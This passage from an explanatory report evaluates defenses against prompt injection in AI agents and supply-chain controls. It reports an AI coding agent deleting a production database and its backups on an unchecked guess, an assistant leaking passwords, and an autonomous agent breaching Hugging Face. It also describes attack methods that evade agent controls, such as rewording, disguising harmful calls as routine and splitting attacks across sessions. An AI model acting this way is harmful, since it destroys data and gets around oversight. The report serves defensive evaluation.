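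3. The model writes a new text, and AutoDojo tests it and adds it to the ranking.
4. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best new text.

The table shows the attack success rates for four defenses with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defense | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters outside text with a classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters outside text with a classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
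| DataFilter | Removes instructions with a language model | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent to a plan and uses a model to judge exceptions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard had the best score against the fixed attack but one of the worst against the adaptive one, so a buyer who ranked these products by their standard AgentDojo results would have made a poor choice.

The user's wording also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions were in some outside text. In the second case, an attacker's text can look like an ordinary item on a to-do list, so a filter has little to detect. The employee's request that the invoice assistant pay this morning's invoice falls between the two cases, because it specifies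 the action but leaves the details to an email.

### Adaptive attacks on controls outside the model

A filter has to recognize hostile text, so new wording can defeat it. Progent and CaMeL instead check what the agent is about to do. Rewording an email doesn't change which accounts a policy permits, so these controls should be harder to defeat. But few researchers have tested them against an attacker who adapts.

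Ma and colleagues' results support the expectation. Their adaptive attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent with GPT-4o-mini. Five defenses had low attack success rates against the fixed attack, and AutoDojo weakened all of them except Progent. They argue that if CaMeL's policies are correct, rewording alone can't defeat it, because it tracks where data came from. CaMeL was the most effective of the 10 defenses overall, but it reduced success on benign tasks the most on four of the five models.

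In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a more targeted test, which covered only Progent and assumed an attacker who knew how it works. The attack disguised a harmful action as a routine, approved step to try to get the language model that updates Progent's policy to permit it. The researchers wrote one attack template by hand and did not search for better wording. They tested an agent running on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks in each of three workplaces. They paired those tasks with every attacker goal and ran each pairing three times.

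| | No defense | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average task success under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but that attack was weak. It succeeded less often overall than the fixed attack it was supposed to improve on, probably because making the request sound routine also made the agent less likely to act on it. The percentages correspond to about 17 successes in 480 runs for the fixed attack and 13 in 480 for the adaptive one, so the difference could easily be chance. The office results can't show which defense is better, because the small agent ignored the planted text there even without protection.

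Progent's developers had already tried adaptive attacks on the policy-updating model, with GPT-4o as the agent, and Narisetty and colleagues report that 0.5% to 4.2% succeeded. The agreement is encouraging, but Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this kind of control. They describe their results as preliminary and not peer reviewed. Progent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

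Neither study included FIDES or FORGE. Narisetty and colleagues also did not test an attacker who uses only actions that the policy already permits, and they name this as the next experiment. That experiment may be the most important one for the invoice company, because a supplier who inflates an invoice needs only a permitted payment to a known account.

### Assuming the model is compromised

A control can look good because the model itself resisted the attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense. Any product added to that agent, including one that does nothing, would show an attack success rate close to zero.

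Muruaga avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker has already won over the model. The test works as follows:

1. The agent starts the user's task and makes its first legitimate tool call.
2. The test software inserts the harmful call that the benchmark lists for the attacker's goal, as if the model had proposed it.
3. The control allows or blocks the call.
4. AgentDojo's code checks whether the attacker reached the goal.

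The control under test, Agentic Principal Chain (APC), sorts tools into broad types, such as reading, writing and sending data outside the organization. It blocks forbidden combinations within a session, such as reading private data and then sending something out. It also blocks actions that don't fit the task declared at the start.

In August 2026, Muruaga reported that 18 of 609 attacks (3.0%) succeeded with APC, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 1.9% to 4.6%. The total is 609 rather than 949 because some attacker goals in AgentDojo have no harmful call to insert. Without APC, roughly 80% of the attacks succeeded, judging from the rates for each type of attack, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as a missing earlier step.

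The 18 failures had two causes. In 14 of them, the legitimate task already involved the same type of action as the attack, so APC couldn't distinguish the two. Twelve of these attacks involved creating calendar events and two involved changing scheduled payments. In the other four failures, the attacker was able to delete a file because the policy had no rule against deleting after reading. The company could add the missing rule in a minute, but stopping the other 14 attacks requires a control that examines arguments, such as the account number.

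The confidence interval is narrower than it should be because it treats the 609 pairs as independent. Two thirds of the failures involved calendar events, so a benchmark with more calendar attacks would have given a much worse rate. Muruaga also corrected faulty settings before the final runs, so APC might do worse on tasks it hadn't been adjusted for.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, APC lowered task success by 13.9 percentage points across all 949 pairs, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving some of the blocked actions.

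Inserting one call also simulates only a mild form of model compromise. A compromised model could spread the harm over several permitted calls or try again after a refusal. Muruaga separately designed 23 attacks that used knowledge of APC. The only prohibited outcome came from splitting an attack between two sessions, which worked because APC discards its record of earlier actions when a session ends. Outside testers might have found other ways to get past APC.

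### How well models resist by themselves

A company cannot tell how much a control helps unless it knows how often attacks succeed without it. Developers now publish some of these rates in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. TechFeed also gives the single-attempt rates for the Gray Swan test, which it says covers coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

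| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
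| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The failure rate of OpenAI's models also depends on where the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of the hidden attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so these numbers don't show whose models are safer.

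*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* tested 13 models in the same public competition. The 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The number of attempts matters at least as much as the model. If every attempt on Opus 4.6's graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts. The measured success rate was 78.6%, which suggests that some scenarios resist repeated attempts while others fail quickly. Testers can't calculate the success rate of repeated attacks from the single-attempt rate, so they have to measure it.

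Buyers need comparisons that test the same model and attacker with and without a control, and Anthropic has published one. In its browser extension, improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The attacker could combine several known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

A rough estimate of the risk that remains after adding a control is

chance of harm = chance the model proposes the harmful call × chance the control allows it

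Multiplying 2.0% for the model by APC's 3.0% for the control gives 0.06%. This is only an illustration, because the two numbers come from different tests. An attacker would also choose a goal that the control handles badly. For example, APC let through 30% of the calendar attacks, which would raise the estimate to 0.6%.

### What zero successes can show

A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

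(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 949 | 0.3% |

After 300 trials without a successful attack, the true success rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 malicious emails would succeed about 10 times. Opus 5's reported rate of zero comes from 129 browser scenarios. If each counts as one trial, the upper bound on the true rate is 2.3%, or about one success in 43 attempts.

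As with tests for backdoors, the bound covers only cases like those tested. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' defense stopped every standard attack on AgentDojo's 949 pairs, which would suggest a true attack success rate below 0.3%. But their own adaptive attacks succeeded in 30% of the Slack cases. The calculation was sound, but all 949 trials used the same attack wording, so they gave very little evidence about any other wording.

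### When most of a scanner's alarms are false

Scanners for malicious models have a different problem, because almost everything they examine is harmless. Let N be the number of repositories, M the number that are malicious, h the scanner's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

hM / [hM + f(N − M)]

The November 2026 scan of Hugging Face covered 3,273,389 repositories and found five malicious ones. Suppose those five are the only ones, and a scanner catches all of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It raises about 3,273 false alarms, so the share of correct alarms is

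5 / (5 + 3,273) ≈ 0.15%

About one alarm in 656 is real. At 10 minutes per alarm, a person would need about 546 hours to check them all. Even with 50 malicious repositories instead of five, only about 1.5% of the alarms would be real.

For half the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless repository in 650,000. By the same 3/n rule, showing that a scanner is this accurate would require scanning nearly two million harmless repositories without a false alarm. Even RE-MOAT's scan of nearly 78,000 files without a false alarm does not rule out a rate that would produce about 126 false alarms across the hub, if we treat each repository as one file.

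False alarms are less of a problem for the invoice company than for the hub. If the company loads 20 models a year, a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces one false alarm every 50 years on average. It can therefore investigate every alarm, even though an alarm on a randomly chosen model would probably be false.

### What a credible test reports

The company can ask a vendor or researcher for the following:

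- The exact model, benchmark version and scoring rules. Undefended GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 39.9% on AgentDojo in Progent's evaluation and 57.7% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' study.
- Attack success with and without the control, on the same model and the same cases.
- Benign task success with and without the control, along with the added time, cost and requests for human approval.
- What the attacker knew about the control, which content the attacker could change and what feedback came back.
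- The success rate after one attempt and after many, with the number of attempts.
- Results for each kind of task and each place where hostile text can enter, since an average can hide a weak spot.
- The number of successes and trials, a confidence interval, and how many different tasks and attacks the trials came from.
- The result when testers insert harmful calls directly, including calls that use only permitted tools.
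- The cause of each remaining failure, in enough detail to tell a missing rule from a limit of the design.
- For a scanner, the false-alarm rate and the share of alarms that would be correct at a realistic number of malicious files.
- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether anyone adjusted the control on the same cases beforehand.

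## What incidents and real use can show

A benchmark measures how often a control stops the attacks that researchers try. The invoice company also wants to know whether companies that use the control lose money or secrets less often than similar companies that don't. Answering that question requires a count of actual harm, the number of companies or installations at risk, and a comparison group. Few published figures include all three.

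Many incident reports show only how many systems were exposed to an attack, not how many were harmed. In November 2026, an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to push a password-stealing program into tens of thousands of code repositories. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), the program ran and sent secrets to the attacker in more than 1,800 of them. Counting every affected repository as a theft would overstate the number of thefts roughly tenfold or more.

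### Why a fall in reported incidents is weak evidence

The number of incidents reported in a year is roughly

reported incidents = users × attacks per user × share of attacks that succeed × share of successes that someone notices and reports

A control is supposed to lower the share of attacks that succeed, but other factors also change the number of detected incidents. If the control halves that share while the number of users doubles, the incident count stays the same. If attackers get better at hiding, the count can fall even when the control does nothing.

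Counts of malicious packages are also hard to interpret. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company Sonatype counted more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025, and that one account published over 150,000 packages within days. If the total includes all of those, one account produced about a third of it. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) cites 459,070 malicious packages for 2024, so the figures suggest a slight fall in 2025, although SC Media's headline describes a surge. The two counts may use different methods, and neither measures how many organizations were harmed.

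Attackers can also move to other platforms. ReversingLabs (2026), a security vendor, found 43% less malware on PyPI in 2025 and 60% less on NuGet, a registry for Microsoft's .NET software. Both registries had been investing in stronger logins and other barriers. But ReversingLabs believes these barriers are driving attackers to less protected platforms, and its overall count of malicious open-source packages rose by 73%. PyPI's users may be safer, while a company that installs from several registries gains little.

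### Asking which control would have stopped an incident

Single incidents can't give a rate, but they can show where a control would have had to act. One way to work this out is to:

1. List the attacker's steps from first access to harm, and mark the ones that are guesses.
2. For each control, find the earliest step it could have seen.
3. State the exact configuration it would have needed at that step.
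4. Ask how easily the attacker could have gone around it.

Hamer and colleagues read 106 reports on the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils cases, extracted the attackers' actions, and matched the techniques with 73 safeguards from ten security frameworks. Only 27 safeguards addressed techniques from all three cases. The highest-ranked were role-based access control (giving each role only the permissions it needs), system monitoring and boundary protection. Three other useful safeguards were missing from every framework, so an organization could follow all ten and still be exposed. The ranking is based on how well safeguards match past techniques and doesn't measure how much they reduce compromise.

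The table applies the four-step method to incidents involving AI components and agents. Three of the incidents had no outside attacker, including the one in which a coding assistant sent passwords to an outside AI service. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a car rental software firm, deleted the production database and its backups with one call to the hosting provider. The agent had guessed that the call would affect only a test environment. The provider recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours. In another case, reported by TechRadar, a company's MCP connection blocked an assistant from reading internal documents, so an employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and it did.

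| Incident | Earliest step a control could have seen | Configuration it needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF models with malicious chat templates | Someone downloads the changed file | Load only the reviewed digest, or use a reviewed template | The hidden program was there from the start in two of the models |
| Malicious releases of agent-framework | The installer selects the new release | A lock file with digests, or a waiting period for new releases | Someone may approve the bad release as an update |
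| Cloned skills that later stole credentials | The skill's files change | Load only the reviewed digest | The first version may already be malicious |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The dataset's code runs | A sandbox with no useful credentials and limited network access | A flaw in the sandbox |
| LiteLLM, at the maintainers | The build system fetches a bad security scanner | A pinned scanner that can't read publishing credentials | The pinned version may be bad |
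| LiteLLM, at its users | The installer selects the new release | A lock file, or a waiting period that also covers indirect dependencies | Nobody may find the malware during the wait |
| Passwords sent to an outside AI service | The assistant opens the settings file | Keep other passwords out of the file and put the needed token behind a proxy | Secrets may also be in environment variables |
| Blocked documents read with an API token | The employee creates the token | Enforce the rule at the document service, not only at the MCP connection | The employee may paste the documents in by hand |
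| PocketOS database | The agent sends the delete request | A token limited to the test environment, or delayed deletion | Nobody may notice within 48 hours |

Hindsight makes this exercise look easier than it is, because the attack is already known. The exercise also leaves out attacks that a control stopped and nobody reported. No incident in the table involves a backdoor in a model's weights, so these cases can't be used to judge how well scanners for such backdoors work.

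### What signatures would protect if a hub were compromised

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and took internal credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the attacker could have had write access even if no unauthorized release was found.

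If the attacker had replaced popular models, users who check for a signature the publisher made independently of the hub would have rejected the replacements. A signature the hub adds at upload would have protected users less, since an attacker inside the hub might have been able to produce one. If a model was unsigned, only people who had recorded its digest earlier would have noticed the change.

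Signatures would also let outsiders check part of Hugging Face's finding without relying on the hub's own logs, because anyone could download a signed model after the break-in and verify it. But the known harm was that attackers stole credentials and accessed internal data, which model signatures could not have prevented.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests between a company's applications and the AI models they use. Because so much traffic goes through it, a gateway is a convenient place for spending limits, logging and an agent's policy checks. LiteLLM is also a PyPI package that companies often install without knowing it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency.

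LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI on 24 March 2026, starting at 10:39 UTC. In both versions, code in the gateway's server program collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords and sent them to a domain with a name similar to LiteLLM's.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain how they think the attack happened. Their build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, and it fetched a compromised release. Every build step shared one environment that held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, so the compromised scanner could read them. The attackers used these credentials to upload packages directly, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. No malicious code entered the project's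 main source code.

PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishers since the start of 2024, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). This didn't help here because the attackers had a publishing token and didn't need to log in. *Small World with High Risks* (2019), a study of npm, had warned about stolen tokens and cited an earlier attack on the package eslint-scope.

LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI, which quarantined them, reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because it carried out the quarantine and breaks the time down into stages. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in that period. PyPI estimates from LiteLLM's usual download rate that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the latest version automatically.

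The other half or so were not. This is unusually good field evidence for pinning because both groups faced the same attack at the same time, and the installations pinned to an earlier version avoided it. LiteLLM's official container image, which pins its dependencies, was also unaffected. The estimate is rough, because it relies on average weekly downloads and one machine can download a package many times. The figures also don't show how many of the 119,000 downloads led to a theft.

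People discovered the malware partly by luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026) reports that they noticed it because a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash the machine. Without the bug, the thefts might have continued for much longer, and the annual incident count would have been lower until somebody found them.

### When controls fail together

Suppose the invoice company's gateway checks each payment against a policy and also sends it to a model judge. In tests with a sound gateway, the policy lets through 3% of harmful payments and the judge misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 0.3% get past both. The general rule, however, is

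P(both fail) = P(policy fails) × P(judge fails, given that the policy failed)

The simple multiplication is correct only if the judge is no more likely to fail when the policy has failed. In other words, the failures have to be independent. A compromised gateway breaks this assumption because it can skip both checks. If c is the chance that the gateway is compromised when an attack arrives, and the two checks are independent otherwise, the chance that both fail is

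c + (1 − c) × 0.03 × 0.10

With c at 1%, the result is about 1.3%, more than four times the simple estimate. Even perfect checks inside the gateway couldn't bring it below 1%.

Controls can also fail together because the same attacks are hard for each of them to catch. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall. If their mistakes were independent of auto mode's, they should have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, but they refused only six. Human review therefore added less than we would expect from the two separate scores.

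LiteLLM's own build system had a similar weakness. The scanner meant to make releases safer shared an environment with the publishing credentials, so when it was compromised, the credentials were no longer protected either. Dholakia and Jaff plan to run tests, security scans and publishing in isolated environments and to replace the stored credentials with short-lived ones. The invoice company could likewise run its account check on the payment server, separate from the gateway, and make the bank credential accessible only there. The payment server would then refuse a compromised gateway's request to pay a stranger.

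### What package registries have measured

Package registries introduced stronger logins and signing before model hubs did, so they have had more time to collect results, but much of what they publish is about adoption. PyPI (2025) reports that trusted publishing, in which an automated build proves its identity instead of storing a long-lived token, accounted for more than 20% of the files uploaded in a year. Attestations accompanied 17% of uploads. PyPI also handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. These figures show that people use the features and that PyPI responds quickly, but they don't measure how many compromises the features prevented.

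*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) comes closer to measuring protection. It examines an optional rule in pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. The rule blocks a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger provenance (evidence of where the release came from). For example, if a project's releases normally carry provenance and a new one has none, someone may have uploaded it with a stolen token.

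Santos-Grueiro ran pnpm on current packages to count wrongly blocked installations, then replayed the rule on 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials. Two of the attacks were on PyPI and the other ten were on npm, and together they involved 41 malicious releases.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many popular packages failed to install? | 16 of 1,000 |
| How many recently updated packages failed? | 7.6% of 997 |
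| How many malicious releases did the rule flag? | 17 |
| How many of those 17 could the attackers have slipped past the rule? | 15, by adding evidence |
| How many malicious releases would a strict one-day wait have kept out? | 36 of 41 |

Among popular packages, 14 of the 16 failures came from a single security fix that the maintainers of the semver package had published by hand. The rule also needs earlier evidence to compare with, and in a wider census of npm malware advisories, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after its compromise, so a similar rule on PyPI would probably have had nothing to compare the malicious versions with.

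The one-day wait did much better and needs no signatures. It would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI quarantined in under three hours. But it works only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. Security researchers scan new packages whether or not anyone installs them, but people notice some malware only when it crashes their machines, and that malware would take longer to find if everyone waited. Waiting also delays urgent fixes unless the company makes exceptions for them.

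SLSA (2026) describes a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, that produced 84 malicious package files with valid signed provenance attestations. The attackers got their code into a cache that TanStack's release process later used. The code then stole the running build's short-lived identity token and published packages under TanStack's name. The attestations correctly named the usual repository and build process, so checking for the expected builder would not have exposed the attack.

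The SLSA project argues that a build platform meeting its level 3 rules would have stopped this route, because separate runs couldn't have shared a poisoned cache. That follows from the rules, but it is the project's judgment of its own standard, not a measurement. The argument also suggests that LiteLLM's move to short-lived credentials will help much less if its build steps are not properly isolated. In TanStack's case, a simple alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the malicious packages within minutes, because both runs that published them ended in failure.

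The evidence for reproducible builds is more indirect. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes attacks on the build from attacks that use stolen credentials to publish a package directly. In recent npm and PyPI incidents of both kinds, the published package differed from the reviewed source code. An independent rebuild could reveal such a difference, and SLSA makes the same argument about TanStack. After their incident, LiteLLM's maintainers compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code, and all matched. None of this shows how often rebuilding has caught an attack before users installed the package.

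These results apply directly to agent frameworks, gateways and local MCP servers, which are ordinary packages, but only partly to models. A stolen token is as useful for replacing a model as a package, so isolated publishing and pinned digests should help in much the same way. But the one-day wait depends on outsiders recognizing malicious behavior quickly, and a backdoor in the weights could go unnoticed for months. No registry could quarantine an email containing a prompt injection, and there is no reviewed source to compare it with, so evidence about tool-call controls has to come from agents in actual use.

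### Studies that could settle the matter

The most convincing design is a staged rollout. A large provider would turn a control on for a randomly chosen half of its customers, then compare the rates of compromise in the two halves before giving it to everyone. Random choice matters because companies that volunteer for a control are probably more careful in other ways.

Compromises are rare, which makes a control's effect on them hard to measure. Suppose 1% of companies suffer one in a year and the control halves that to 0.5%. A study would need about 4,700 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It would probably need more, because one bad package can hit hundreds of companies at once, so the cases are not independent. Only a registry, a model hub or a very large vendor could run such a study. A more practical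 outcome to measure might be the number of blocked and completed unauthorized actions, which are more frequent than thefts.

Without random assignment, researchers can compare groups that already have different rules. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) did this with PyPI, Maven Central, Docker Hub and Hugging Face, the last of which had no stated policy on signing at the time. The study compared how much people signed and how well, not how often attackers succeeded. Researchers could also compare infections among users of pnpm 10 and pnpm 11, which introduced a default one-day wait before installing new releases. However, people who update promptly may differ in other ways, and the default still allows a newer release if no older one fits.

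Planted test artifacts can show much sooner whether a control is switched on and working. The invoice company could put a copy of its approved model, with one byte changed, on its internal server and see whether the loader rejects it. It could also send the assistant an email asking for payment to a test account the company owns. If the controls block all 30 such tests, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for similar cases is about 10%. Anthropic's permission study used this design with dangerous commands, though its testers knew they were in a test environment. Such artifacts should stay on a company's own systems, because a stranger might download one from a public hub.

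An unannounced red-team exercise goes further because skilled people attack a working organization whose staff don't know when to expect it. It can show whether anyone notices, how long that takes, and which controls fail together. Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code, was close to this. It revealed a weakness, but the 25 attempts that followed tested only one prompt and had no comparison group. Repeating an exercise with and without a security control, in several companies, would produce much stronger evidence.

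Shared incident records would help with attacks too rare for any one company to study. Part of this exists already: the GitHub Advisory Database lists malicious packages, and Santos-Grueiro used it for the npm census. The advisories identify bad versions, but a study of controls also needs to know who was exposed and what they had switched on. A useful record of the LiteLLM attack would give, for each participating company:

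- the number of machines that use LiteLLM, including those that never received a bad version
- whether the company used lock files, a waiting period or network limits on the day
- how many machines installed the malware, and on how many it ran
- whether any secrets left the company, and how anyone knows
- who noticed, and how long it took.

Companies have good reasons not to publish such details under their own names. A registry or an insurer could collect them in confidence and publish only the totals, as long as it also included companies that had no incidents.
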